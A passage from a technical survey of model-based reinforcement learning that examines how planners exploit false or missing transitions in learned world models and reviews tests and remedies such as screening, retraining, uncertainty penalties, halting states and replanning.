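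In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the generated monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller could move so that it disappeared. The controller received the prediction network's internal state as input, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

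A vanishing fireball is a false transition, because moving around doesn't extinguish fireballs in the real game. A monster that never shoots is a missing transition, because the model gives almost no probability to something that happens all the time. Both errors make the agent overconfident, the first by adding an escape and the second by removing a danger.

Ha and Schmidhuber also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated game is. At a low temperature, the network nearly always produces the outcome it assigns the highest probability, and unlikely outcomes become more common as the temperature rises. The table shows average survival in time steps.

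| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived for almost the maximum time in the model but did slightly worse than random moves in the game. The model's monsters didn't shoot, whatever the controller did, because the network never switched to the outcomes in which a fireball forms. The controller therefore had nothing to learn from. Raising the temperature brought the shots back and made the model harder to manipulate. It doesn't remove false transitions, because it makes all unlikely outcomes more common, whether or not they are possible in the game. At 1.15, the controller did better in the game than in the noisier model. At 1.30, the noise was so great that both scores fell.

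The scores in the model did not show that 1.15 was the best setting. A developer who saw only those scores would have chosen 0.1, which did worst in the real game.

### Grasps that miss

More recent models have the same weakness. Sommer and Schilling's planner, RP1, is a neural network that improves a plan in several rounds. In each round, the world model predicts the plan's outcome. RP1 then revises the plan using the estimated number of steps left to the goal and how small changes to the actions would affect that estimate. In the OGBench Cube task, a robot arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal position, using only camera images.

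RP1 did well on this task, but among its failures, Sommer and Schilling found grasps that missed the cube even though LeWorldModel predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. RP1 had trained inside a frozen copy of that model, where such a grasp worked as well as a real one. Sommer and Schilling point out that a better search can't fix this, because the model already predicts that the plan will succeed.

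They then ran the trained planner in the simulator, trained the world model further on the resulting episodes (including failures), and retrained the planner on the corrected model. The table shows success rates for goals 25 steps away. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these tasks, so the adjusted score measures how much of the remaining 44% the planner gains.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted before | Adjusted after |
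|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

Failures fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with PLDM. Some of this improvement may come from additional data about the task, so it doesn't show exactly how many failures exploitation had caused. False grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel but didn't disappear, and Sommer and Schilling leave open when exploitation will recur.

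The benchmark's raw scores also make the problem easy to miss. With PLDM, the planner achieved only two thirds of the possible improvement over doing nothing, even though its raw score was 85.3%.

### When a wrong transition does no harm

The exact form of the simulation lemma implies that predicting the wrong next state does no harm if it has the same value as the real one. For example, a model can predict that a robot will reach the wrong end of a corridor without harm if both ends are equally far from the charger. The predicted state doesn't have to exist. If a push leads to a state worth 10 half the time and to a state worth 4 otherwise, a model that always predicts an imaginary state worth 7 gives the push the right value.

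Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. The Bellman update of v at a state s is

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ],

the expected reward of following π for one step plus the discounted expected value of v at the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

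This is a much weaker requirement than getting the transitions right. A model with 100 states has 99 free probabilities for each state and action, and matching the expected value of one function still leaves up to 98 free. Grimm and colleagues argue that a model's limited capacity should go to what affects planning rather than to every detail of the environment. They prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, and that only the true model is left when all policies and functions are included.

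A model's errors may therefore be harmless for one task but not for another. If someone moves the charger to one end of the corridor, the two ends have different values and the model's mistake matters. The same can happen when the planner finds a new policy, because equivalence for the old policies doesn't guarantee equivalence for the new one.

An almost value-equivalent model is also not enough if the goal has no time limit. In the locked-door example, a false exit with probability ε changes the Bellman update for the room by only γε, but it raises the room's long-run value from 0 to 1.

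MuZero is the best-known system that learns a model of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues trained it to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). The model converts the board or screen into a hidden state and updates that state for each imagined move. The training does not require the hidden state to match a real position.

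MuZero's search doesn't have access to the game's rules, except for the list of legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the search tree, the planner can consider illegal moves and continue after the game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examines the search tree by converting hidden states back into board positions. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the tree included moves onto occupied points and moves after the end of the game. The converted images of these states were blurry, a sign that the network hadn't seen anything like them. But the predicted values stayed accurate as long as the search didn't go too far past the end of the game, so the false transitions did little damage.

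MuZero matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, a similar system that knows the rules, in Go, chess and shogi. In Go, it performed as well as a search with a perfect model when both had ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari games, its performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model may be less accurate in Atari.

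This is strong evidence that planning can work with a model that includes impossible transitions. But MuZero keeps training on the results of the moves its search recommends, so when it plays an overrated move, the outcome becomes training data that can correct the error. A model trained once on a fixed set of recordings gets no such corrections. Even MuZero's model seems to be reliable only for play similar to its own. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) cites an analysis in which He and colleagues found that MuZero's model predicts well on the trajectories it trained on but generalizes poorly to policies it hasn't seen.

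### Errors that affect the decision

Wang, Fan and Huang tested directly whether it matters where a model's errors are. In their grid world, an agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe colours and moving distractions.

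The experiment compared 55 models, all used with the same kind of planner. Forty-eight were made by adding different amounts of noise to the true next state, and the other seven were trained neural networks. Across the models, total prediction error had only a weak rank correlation with success (−0.25), while error on the six relevant numbers had a strong one (−0.84). The following three models show the difference.

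| Model | Total error | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 97% |
| Noise only on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 37% |

Small errors in position had no effect because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. Larger errors in the relevant numbers hurt performance more the further ahead it planned, because noise accumulated with each imagined step.

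The relevant numbers depend on the task. In a second version, one colour determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a fatal hazard. Noise on that colour reduced success from 97% to 82%. Noise on another colour had no effect on success, although that model's total error was slightly larger.

The experiment's design partly guarantees its main result. The planner rates predicted states with a table of exact values that ignores the six irrelevant numbers, so errors in them can't influence its choice. A planner with a learned value estimate might respond to those errors. The strong correlation comes from the 48 artificial models. Among the seven neural networks, neither measure of error predicted success. The network with the lowest relevant error, 0.011, was trained only on the relevant numbers, but it succeeded just 4% of the time.

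Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. For a step on which the agent picks it up, the network predicted a "carrying" number of 0.19 on average, but the door opens only above 0.5. The planner therefore found no way through the wall and never reached the goal, even though the network's total error was no higher than that of artificial models with a 97% success rate. A mistake about one rare event barely changes an average over all transitions, but here every successful plan depended on that event.

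Even an average over relevant errors can mislead if the recorded actions differ from the ones the planner considers. Zhang and colleagues, who showed that a mistake about rarely varied actions can have little effect on the training loss, also tested how such a mistake affects planning. They generated data with six levels of action coverage, keeping the overall spread of the actions the same. The actions ranged from completely determined by the current state at the lowest level to independent of it at the highest.

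At each level, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100,000 transitions, with five training runs for each of four ways of turning the two-dimensional state into an observation. The planner always chose from the same 210 six-step action sequences, picking the one whose predicted end point was closest to the goal. Each of the 180 goals was the exact end point of at least one sequence, so a planner with a perfect model would have made no error.

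At the lowest level of coverage, the models were accurate for actions like those in the data but badly wrong for others. The planner then often picked action sequences that ended far from where the model predicted. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as coverage rose, almost to zero at the higher levels. The planner chose from the same list of sequences with every model, so differences in search can't explain the improvement.

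The system has linear dynamics and only two state variables, so the experiment can't show how much coverage a robot would need. It does show that poor coverage can mislead a planner even when it compares only a few hundred simple plans and has no powerful optimizer to find the model's errors.

### A test procedure

To test whether a planner exploits the model's errors, developers should start by running the plans it chooses and comparing the predicted returns with the actual ones. They should do the same for a sample of other plans, such as recorded ones, because overestimating every plan's return by the same amount doesn't change which plan the planner chooses. A larger gap for the chosen plans suggests that the planner is exploiting the model's errors.

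Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *CriticJEPA* for a robot in a simulated maze. They saved the simulator's state at 300 points and, from each saved state, ran eight action sequences from recorded data and eight that a search had optimized in the model. Measured in the model's feature space, the real distance from the target was on average 1.9 units larger than predicted for the recorded sequences and 17.4 units larger for the optimized ones.

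The model also lost its ability to compare plans once they were optimized. It identified the best of eight recorded sequences 27% of the time, but the best of eight optimized ones only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing (12.5%). Testing this model only on recorded actions would therefore have greatly overstated how well it could guide a search.

The number of test runs limits what this comparison can detect. If a false shortcut affects 1% of the planner's choices, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the failures could be dangerous, the runs should take place in a simulator that doesn't share the learned model's errors.

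The next step is to give the planner more search and see whether real performance improves along with predicted performance. Liu and colleagues did this at 720 points in the maze. The first ten rounds of optimization reduced the real distance to the target from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 rounds it was 22.8, and after 90 it was 23.4. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between predicted and real distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7. In this case, stopping early would have saved computing time without hurting performance.

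Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates in two environments. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In Metaworld, a robot arm does tasks such as opening a door.

| Environment | World model | Tasks solved, normal search | Tasks solved, four times the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96 tasks) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
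| Metaworld (112 tasks) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld (112 tasks) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

In Metaworld, the larger search found plans with lower predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but changes in predicted cost had almost no correlation with changes in real cost. The increase from 27 to 34 solved tasks could easily be due to chance. In PushT, plans with lower predicted cost also tended to have lower real cost. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports an even larger benefit from search on the same task, with single-plan success rising from 12.5% to 67.4%. More search can therefore help, but it is harmful, or at least wasteful, when it lowers only the predicted cost.

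A failed plan doesn't prove that the model was wrong. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced a learned model's predictions with the real environment and left the search unchanged. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse than with the learned model. The planner failed because the search never found a good plan.

To find out which problem they have, developers can take a plan that is known to work and score it with the planner's own model. If the known plan scores better than the planner's choice, the search missed it. If it scores worse, the model gives a better score to a plan that fails than to one that works. In PushT with DINO-WM, Jia and colleagues found that the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures. In Metaworld with the same type of model, the search was at fault in none of the 67 failures. Each time, the planner had evaluated at least one plan that scored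 as well as the known solution or better.

Jia and colleagues then checked whether the fault lay in the predictions or in how the planner measures distance from the goal. They compared this distance in pairs of Metaworld plans, one successful and one failed. The successful plan had the smaller distance in 94% of pairs when it was calculated from real outcomes, but in only 54%, close to chance, when it was calculated from the model's predictions. The fault therefore lay in the predictions, since the distance measure worked on real outcomes.

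Scoring a known plan also reveals excessive caution, which comparing predicted and real returns can miss. For example, if someone shows that a door opens but the model still assigns no value to a plan that goes through it, the error is obvious.

Developers should repeat these tests whenever the model changes, even if the change seems purely technical. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor to 6 bits, the share of PushT failures caused by wrong scores rose from 22% to 80%.

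A low "model error" in a published evaluation may not rule out that the planner is exploiting the model's errors, depending on how the evaluation defines a search error. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) attributes a failure to the model only if no planner with the same model and computing budget could have avoided it. Choosing a plan that the model overrates therefore counts as a search error if another planner could have avoided the failure.

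Finally, developers should inspect the plans with the highest predicted scores for steps that break known rules, such as passing through a wall or lifting an object without touching it. If the model works with hidden states, they first need to translate these into something they can check. Liu and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read maze positions from the model's features. On 24 tasks where some runs succeeded and others failed, 2.34% of the planner's intermediate targets were inside walls in failed runs, compared with 0.89% in successful runs.

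Impossible steps can be harmless, as MuZero's are, so developers should remove each one and plan again to see whether the choice or its value changes. A decoder has learned only from real states, so it can make an impossible state look normal. A plan that looks plausible therefore still needs to be tested in the real environment. For a long-run goal, developers should first check steps that lead out of places where the agent would otherwise stay forever.

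## Detect false transitions, correct the model and limit the planner

A developer whose planner exploits its model's errors can screen the model's predictions, retrain the model or restrict the planner. Screening takes the least work to try because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Screening predictions

*MEND*, published in September 2026, screens predictions without labels marking them right or wrong. It distinguishes unreachable states, which no action leads to, from wrong outcomes, which only a different action would lead to.

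The method adds a small network to DINO-WM, a world model that represents each image as 196 patches. The network trains on about 500 recorded trajectories. Training adds random noise to the next state in each real transition, and the network learns to estimate the change that would remove the noise. Given a prediction from the world model, the network estimates the change that would make it a plausible successor of the current state. A large change suggests a hallucination. The patches with the largest changes show where the error is, and applying part of the change corrects the prediction.

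In the evaluation, predictions counted as wrong if their error was above the median. Given one wrong and one correct prediction, the detector scored the wrong one as more suspicious 80% of the time in Wall, where a robot has to pass through a narrow doorway, and 69% of the time in a maze. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple Gaussian model of valid states gave 65% in Wall and 63% in the maze.

A detector with 80% accuracy on such pairs is much less useful when false transitions are rare. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of correct predictions raise an alarm. The detector then catches about a third of wrong predictions. If one prediction in 1,000 is wrong, only about one alarm in 155 flags a wrong prediction.

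The detector also isn't suited to catching wrong outcomes, because it doesn't use the action. Giving it the action didn't help, and a separate check of whether the action explained the predicted change did no better than chance. *MEND* attributes this to the world model, which receives the action as input and so tends to produce predictions that fit the action, even when hallucinated. Most of the mistakes in Detkov and Thomson's small worlds were wrong outcomes, so a detector like this would probably accept many of them. It can't find missing transitions either, since it only checks states that the model predicts.

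One correction step improved at least 98% of predictions, but reduced the average error by only 6.4% in Wall and 3.0% in the maze. The benefit disappeared in longer rollouts unless the correction was repeated at every step, and even then it shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth. The method can move a prediction towards the set of reachable states, but it can't identify the correct one. Nobody has yet tested whether the corrections improve a planner's decisions.

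Any detector also protects less as the planner searches more plans. In the earlier example with 1,000 routes, a detector that removes 80% of false shortcuts lowers the planner's chance of finding one from 63% to 18%. With 10,000 routes and the same detector, the chance rises to 86%, because the planner has more opportunities to find a shortcut that the detector misses.

### Surprise at impossible transitions

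*No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, August 2026) tested whether world models make larger prediction errors on impossible transitions. Boylan and Hokamp measured the model's error in predicting the next state in recorded clips of a robot pushing a block or moving a cube. They then replaced either the action or the real next state with one from another clip. The surprise ratio is the error on the altered transition divided by the error on the original.

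The test covered LeWorldModel and a variant that also learns to identify which action caused each transition. Average ratios ranged from about 10 to about 1,250. In every combination of model, task and alteration, the altered transition had the larger error in at least 99.95% of clips.

This is good evidence that the models can detect large discrepancies after the next observation arrives. During planning, the model has no observation to compare with its prediction, so a false prediction produces no surprise. The altered transitions were also much cruder than the errors that planners exploit. LeWorldModel's average ratio was about 835 for sudden changes of state in the cube task, but a model of the same type predicted the false grasps that Sommer and Schilling found.

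A higher ratio doesn't mean that a model is better for planning. In the cube task, the variant had lower ratios than LeWorldModel but solved more planning problems (79% compared with 66%). Boylan and Hokamp warn against comparing ratios between models, because a model with a very small normal error can have a very large ratio without better dynamics.

Comparing each prediction with the next observation can still help detect model errors while an agent is operating. If a model predicts with certainty that a door will open, one failed push reveals the mistake. But if it gives a locked door a 0.1% chance of opening on each push, no single failure is surprising, so the check has to count failures over time. It takes about 3,000 failed pushes before the model's probability of getting no openings falls to 5%.

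### Retraining where data is thin

More training data can remove errors from the model, whereas detection only flags them. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (June 2026) argue that world models hallucinate mainly where training data is scarce. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation and arcade games, and trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks.

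They describe three kinds of failure. The encoder can misrepresent the scene, for example by replacing the walls of a new maze with those of a maze from the training data. The model's predictions can be almost independent of the agent's actions. A long rollout can include an impossible event, such as a ball reappearing in play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang predict these failures with three signals, each divided by the amount of motion in the scene:

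- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction changes during the last steps of generating it
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random seeds.

On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the rollout. The signals were about as good as the amount of motion alone at identifying tasks where the model did worse than repeating the last frame. Given one such task and one other task, the signals ranked the pair correctly 92% to 94% of the time, and motion did so 93% of the time. The signals were better than motion at identifying tasks where the model ignored actions, ranking 87% to 89% of pairs correctly compared with 80% for motion.

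These tests show that the signals can find difficult tasks and sequences, which is easier than finding a single false transition. Differences between seeds can also reflect real randomness. For example, a perfect model of a door that opens 80% of the time gives different predictions for different seeds, while a model that always predicts a false opening makes the same prediction for every seed.

To test prevention, Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories for each of the ten tasks the model had never seen and for each of ten familiar tasks. They varied how the agent acted during collection, retrained the model on each resulting dataset and used it for planning. The table shows results on the unseen tasks. Rollout quality is in decibels relative to repeating the last frame, and the task score runs from 0 to 1.

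| Source of the new data | Rollout quality | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for a high hallucination signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

For comparison, random actions without planning scored 0.118. Retraining on data collected by seeking out likely hallucinations achieved about 90% of the score from expert data, without needing an expert. Retraining on recordings of an idle or random agent greatly improved the predicted images but made planning worse than no retraining. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little, but the result is a strong reason to judge new data by its effect on planning.

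Retraining also has to include the part of the model that is wrong. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics on random or idle behaviour, rollouts were still more than 11 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. The encoder still represented the new scenes incorrectly, so the dynamics started from the wrong state. Retraining both the encoder and the dynamics fixed most of the problem.

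Calling support errors "preventable" is too strong, because more data can't prove a transition impossible and can still miss rare events. A hallucination signal may also stay low where the model is confidently wrong. Developers should therefore include the planner's own failed plans in the data, as Sommer and Schilling did.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

Some false transitions will survive screening and retraining, so the developer can also discourage the planner from using doubtful parts of the model. Much of the research on this concerns agents that learn entirely from recordings and can't collect new data.

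Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each step in the model:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ u(s,a).

Here u(s,a) is an upper bound on the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and u bounds this error in total variation distance, λ = γ/(1−γ) is large enough to guarantee that no policy's penalized value in the model exceeds its true value. The proof uses the exact form of the simulation lemma. The chosen policy's true value is also lower than any other policy's by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u accumulated under that other policy in the model.

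In the locked door example, with γ = 0.999 and a false exit of probability 0.001, the model values waiting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct penalty subtracts about 0.001 for each step of waiting, and the model predicts about 500 discounted steps. The penalties add up to 0.5, which cancels the value of the false exit, so the planner takes the safe option worth 0.3.

The penalty has to be larger for the false exit than for the safe option. If u is 0.001 for every state and action, all plans lose the same amount and the planner waits at the door as before. A penalty with a fixed λ also fails for average reward. In the model, the robot needs 1/ε attempts on average and loses λε on each, so its expected total loss is λ, however small ε is. It then collects a reward of 1 at every step forever, so its average reward in the model is still 1.

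The true error is unknown in practice, so Yu and colleagues train several networks, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and use the largest standard deviation as u. They tune λ by hand and acknowledge that the estimate has no theoretical guarantee, but it can still work well. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle, but the recordings came from a robot learning to run straight ahead. A policy trained in the model without a penalty scored 14, and one trained with the penalty scored 2,531, more than the best recorded run.

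Researchers still use this approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents the same formula and describes disagreement among several models as the usual measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with PPO, a common method for training policies, and applies it to real robots.

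### Halting in unfamiliar places

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. A detector marks a state-action pair as known only if it can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most α. Every other pair leads to an added state called HALT, which gives a large negative reward and which the agent can't leave. This removes false routes through unfamiliar places and discourages the planner from entering places where the model may have missed dangers. It also blocks good routes for which the recordings contain too little evidence.

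The bound on the resulting loss includes the full range of possible values multiplied by E[γ^T], where T is the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 if T = 100 and 0.007 if T = 500. Without discounting, the factor is 1 whenever the best policy is certain to take an unknown action eventually, so the bound guarantees nothing.

HALT can protect a long-run goal if the detector is strict enough. If the detector marks pushing the locked door as unknown, the push leads to HALT in the model and the planner gains nothing by waiting. But when α is 0.01, a false exit with probability 0.001 counts as known, and the long-run value in the model is still 1. For long-run goals, the detector therefore has to flag every exit that may not exist, however small its probability in the model.

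A recent version, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends the imagined trajectory when the agent enters an unreliable region and gives zero reward from then on. Developers who use zero should check whether their other rewards are negative. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its charger, entering the unreliable region stops the losses, so the planner may steer the robot there.

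### Training the model against the planner

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) alternates, without estimating uncertainty, between improving the policy and changing the model to make that policy do worse, while requiring the model to keep predicting the recorded transitions accurately. This is a form of robust planning in which the data determine the uncertainty set. The set contains every model whose squared total variation distance from the fitted model, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is below a limit.

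Removing a false exit with probability 0.001 adds at most 0.000001 to this average, so the average barely restricts such corrections. Where there is no data, the model can change without restriction, so it can add dangers that the recordings lack. But with softmax or Gaussian outputs, the exit's probability stays above zero, so for a long-run goal the locked door still opens eventually in the model.

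In theory, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value with high probability. The learned policy also performs nearly as well as any policy whose states and actions the data cover well. The bound on the difference grows with 1/(1−γ)² and with the square root of a coverage ratio. If a policy spends 10% of its discounted time on an action that makes up 0.1% of the data, this ratio can be as high as 100, which makes the bound ten times larger than it would be at a ratio of 1. These results assume that the algorithm finds the worst model in the set, but Rigter and colleagues approximate it with alternating training steps.

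*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for several of these methods on 12 datasets of simulated walking and running. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, MOPO averages 70, RAMBO averages 68, and MOBILE, a later method that also uses an uncertainty penalty, averages 80.

### When all the models agree on the same error

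Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, measures how much their predictions vary, not whether they are right. Suppose every door in the recordings opened, and five networks each predict a 90% chance that a new door will open. They agree, so a penalty based on disagreement is zero even if the door is locked.

Networks trained on the same data with the same architecture often make the same errors. Some of these errors come from the design. If every network mixes 1% of uniform probability into its predictions, as DreamerV3 does, they all include the same false transitions. Networks that predict a single next state can all predict the average of two real outcomes, even if that average never occurs. Yu and colleagues' measure, the largest predicted standard deviation, can also be small when every network is confidently wrong.

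Adding more networks doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each of 1,000 routes has a 0.01% chance of containing a false shortcut that appears in every network. The planner then has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that a disagreement penalty can't detect, whether the ensemble has five members or 50. Training the members on different data or using different types of model can help, as long as the differences affect the shared error. A rule that forbids robots from passing through walls is more reliable because it doesn't depend on what the networks learned.

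### A perfect model can still lead to failure

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones and left everything else unchanged. MOBILE's average score on nine sets of recordings fell from 97 to 39, and on one of them it fell from 113 to 6. With the true dynamics, the uncertainty penalties are zero, so all methods that rely on them become the same algorithm. The drop suggests that the penalties do more than correct for model errors, because otherwise these methods should do at least as well with a perfect model.

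The problem comes from how these methods train their value estimates. To limit accumulated errors, they simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. Each update computes a state's value from the estimate for the next state. Suppose the trajectories have ten steps and the robot needs at least ten steps to reach a certain corner from any recorded state. The corner then appears only at the end of a trajectory. Updates to other states use the corner's estimated value, but no update corrects it. If that estimate is too high, the policy steers towards the corner and the error spreads to other states.

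Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. In a small test environment with perfect dynamics, inserting the correct values at just 0.4% of states prevented the failure. In the main benchmark, the value estimates grew so large that only imagined rewards of around 100 million could have explained them, but the rewards stayed below 10.

Uncertainty penalties had accidentally hidden this problem, because the models also tend to be less certain far from the recorded data. Sims and colleagues instead propose RAVL, which trains several value estimates and uses the lowest one in each update. Its average score was 94 with learned dynamics and 96 with the true dynamics.

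Value continuity guarantees don't rule out this kind of failure, because they assume the planner finds the best policy in the model. The result means that a good benchmark score for a penalized method is weak evidence that the penalty catches false transitions. It doesn't show that model errors are harmless in general, because the benchmark's learned models were already very accurate. Developers with a simulator can repeat the test by planning with the true dynamics. If performance collapses, they should fix the value estimates first.

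### Replanning after real steps

Replanning limits how far the agent follows a wrong prediction. Suppose a model omits a drift of 1 centimetre per step. An agent that carries out a 50-step plan without checking its position ends up half a metre off course. If it observes its position and replans every five steps, it drifts at most 5 centimetres before it can correct its course.

*Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, October 2026) describes a planner that grows a tree of possible action sequences inside DINO-WM. The planner carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, then discards the tree and starts again from a new camera image. Unlike classical motion planners, it doesn't check each path for collisions, because Gao and colleagues assume that the world model won't predict motion into obstacles.

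On a real robot arm that had to position itself or push a 5-centimetre cube, the best version solved 29 of 30 problems. Two standard optimizers, CEM and MPPI, each solved 23. The difference was largest when the arm had to go around the cube before pushing it. The best version solved nine of those ten problems, compared with five for the optimizers. All the planners used the same replanning loop, so the improvement came from a better search. The optimizers often failed to find the detour and got stuck again when they replanned. The study didn't test a planner that never replans, so we can't tell how much replanning contributed.

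Gao and colleagues also point out that reaching the goal in the model doesn't guarantee success in the real environment. The model may place the current state close enough to the goal to count as finished before the task is done, and the search would then return an empty plan. They prevent this by requiring the tree to reach a minimum size.

Replanning comes too late if the first action can't be undone. A robot that steps into a stairwell because its model predicts a floor there will fall before it can use the next observation to replan. Actions like this need a check before the agent takes them, such as a known rule, a test in a separate simulator or approval from a person.

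Replanning also doesn't stop the robot from waiting at the locked door, as the earlier example showed. A simple counter outside the planner can fix this by ruling out an action after a set number of failures. With γ = 0.999, giving up on the door after 100 pushes reduces the value of the safe option from 0.3 to 0.27, while waiting forever reduces it to 0. The delay doesn't affect the long-run average reward, as long as the safe option is still available. But if the door can open, with a 1 in 1,000 chance on each push, the robot will give up too early about 90% of the time.

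| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Suitable objectives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening predictions | False transitions to unreachable states | Discounted or short | Accepts states that another action could reach; many false alarms |
| Comparing predictions with observations | False and missing transitions, once they cause a visible mismatch | Tasks where mistakes can be undone | Slow to reveal a false exit with a tiny probability |
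| Retraining on targeted data | False and missing transitions | Discounted or short; long-run goals also need known rules | Rare events stay missing and false probabilities stay above zero |
| Uncertainty penalty | False transitions to good states and missing dangers, where u is high | Discounted | No penalty for errors that all the models share |
| Halting state | The same errors in unfamiliar places | Discounted; long-run if the detector flags every doubtful exit | Blocks useful routes; small false exits can pass as known |
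| Adversarial model | False transitions to good states and missing dangers | Discounted | Training may not find the worst case or reach a probability of zero |
| Replanning | Drift from small prediction errors | Tasks where mistakes can be undone | Can't undo a harmful first action or end a futile wait |
| Limit on failed attempts | Waiting for a false exit | Discounted or long-run, if a safe alternative remains | Gives up on real exits that open rarely |
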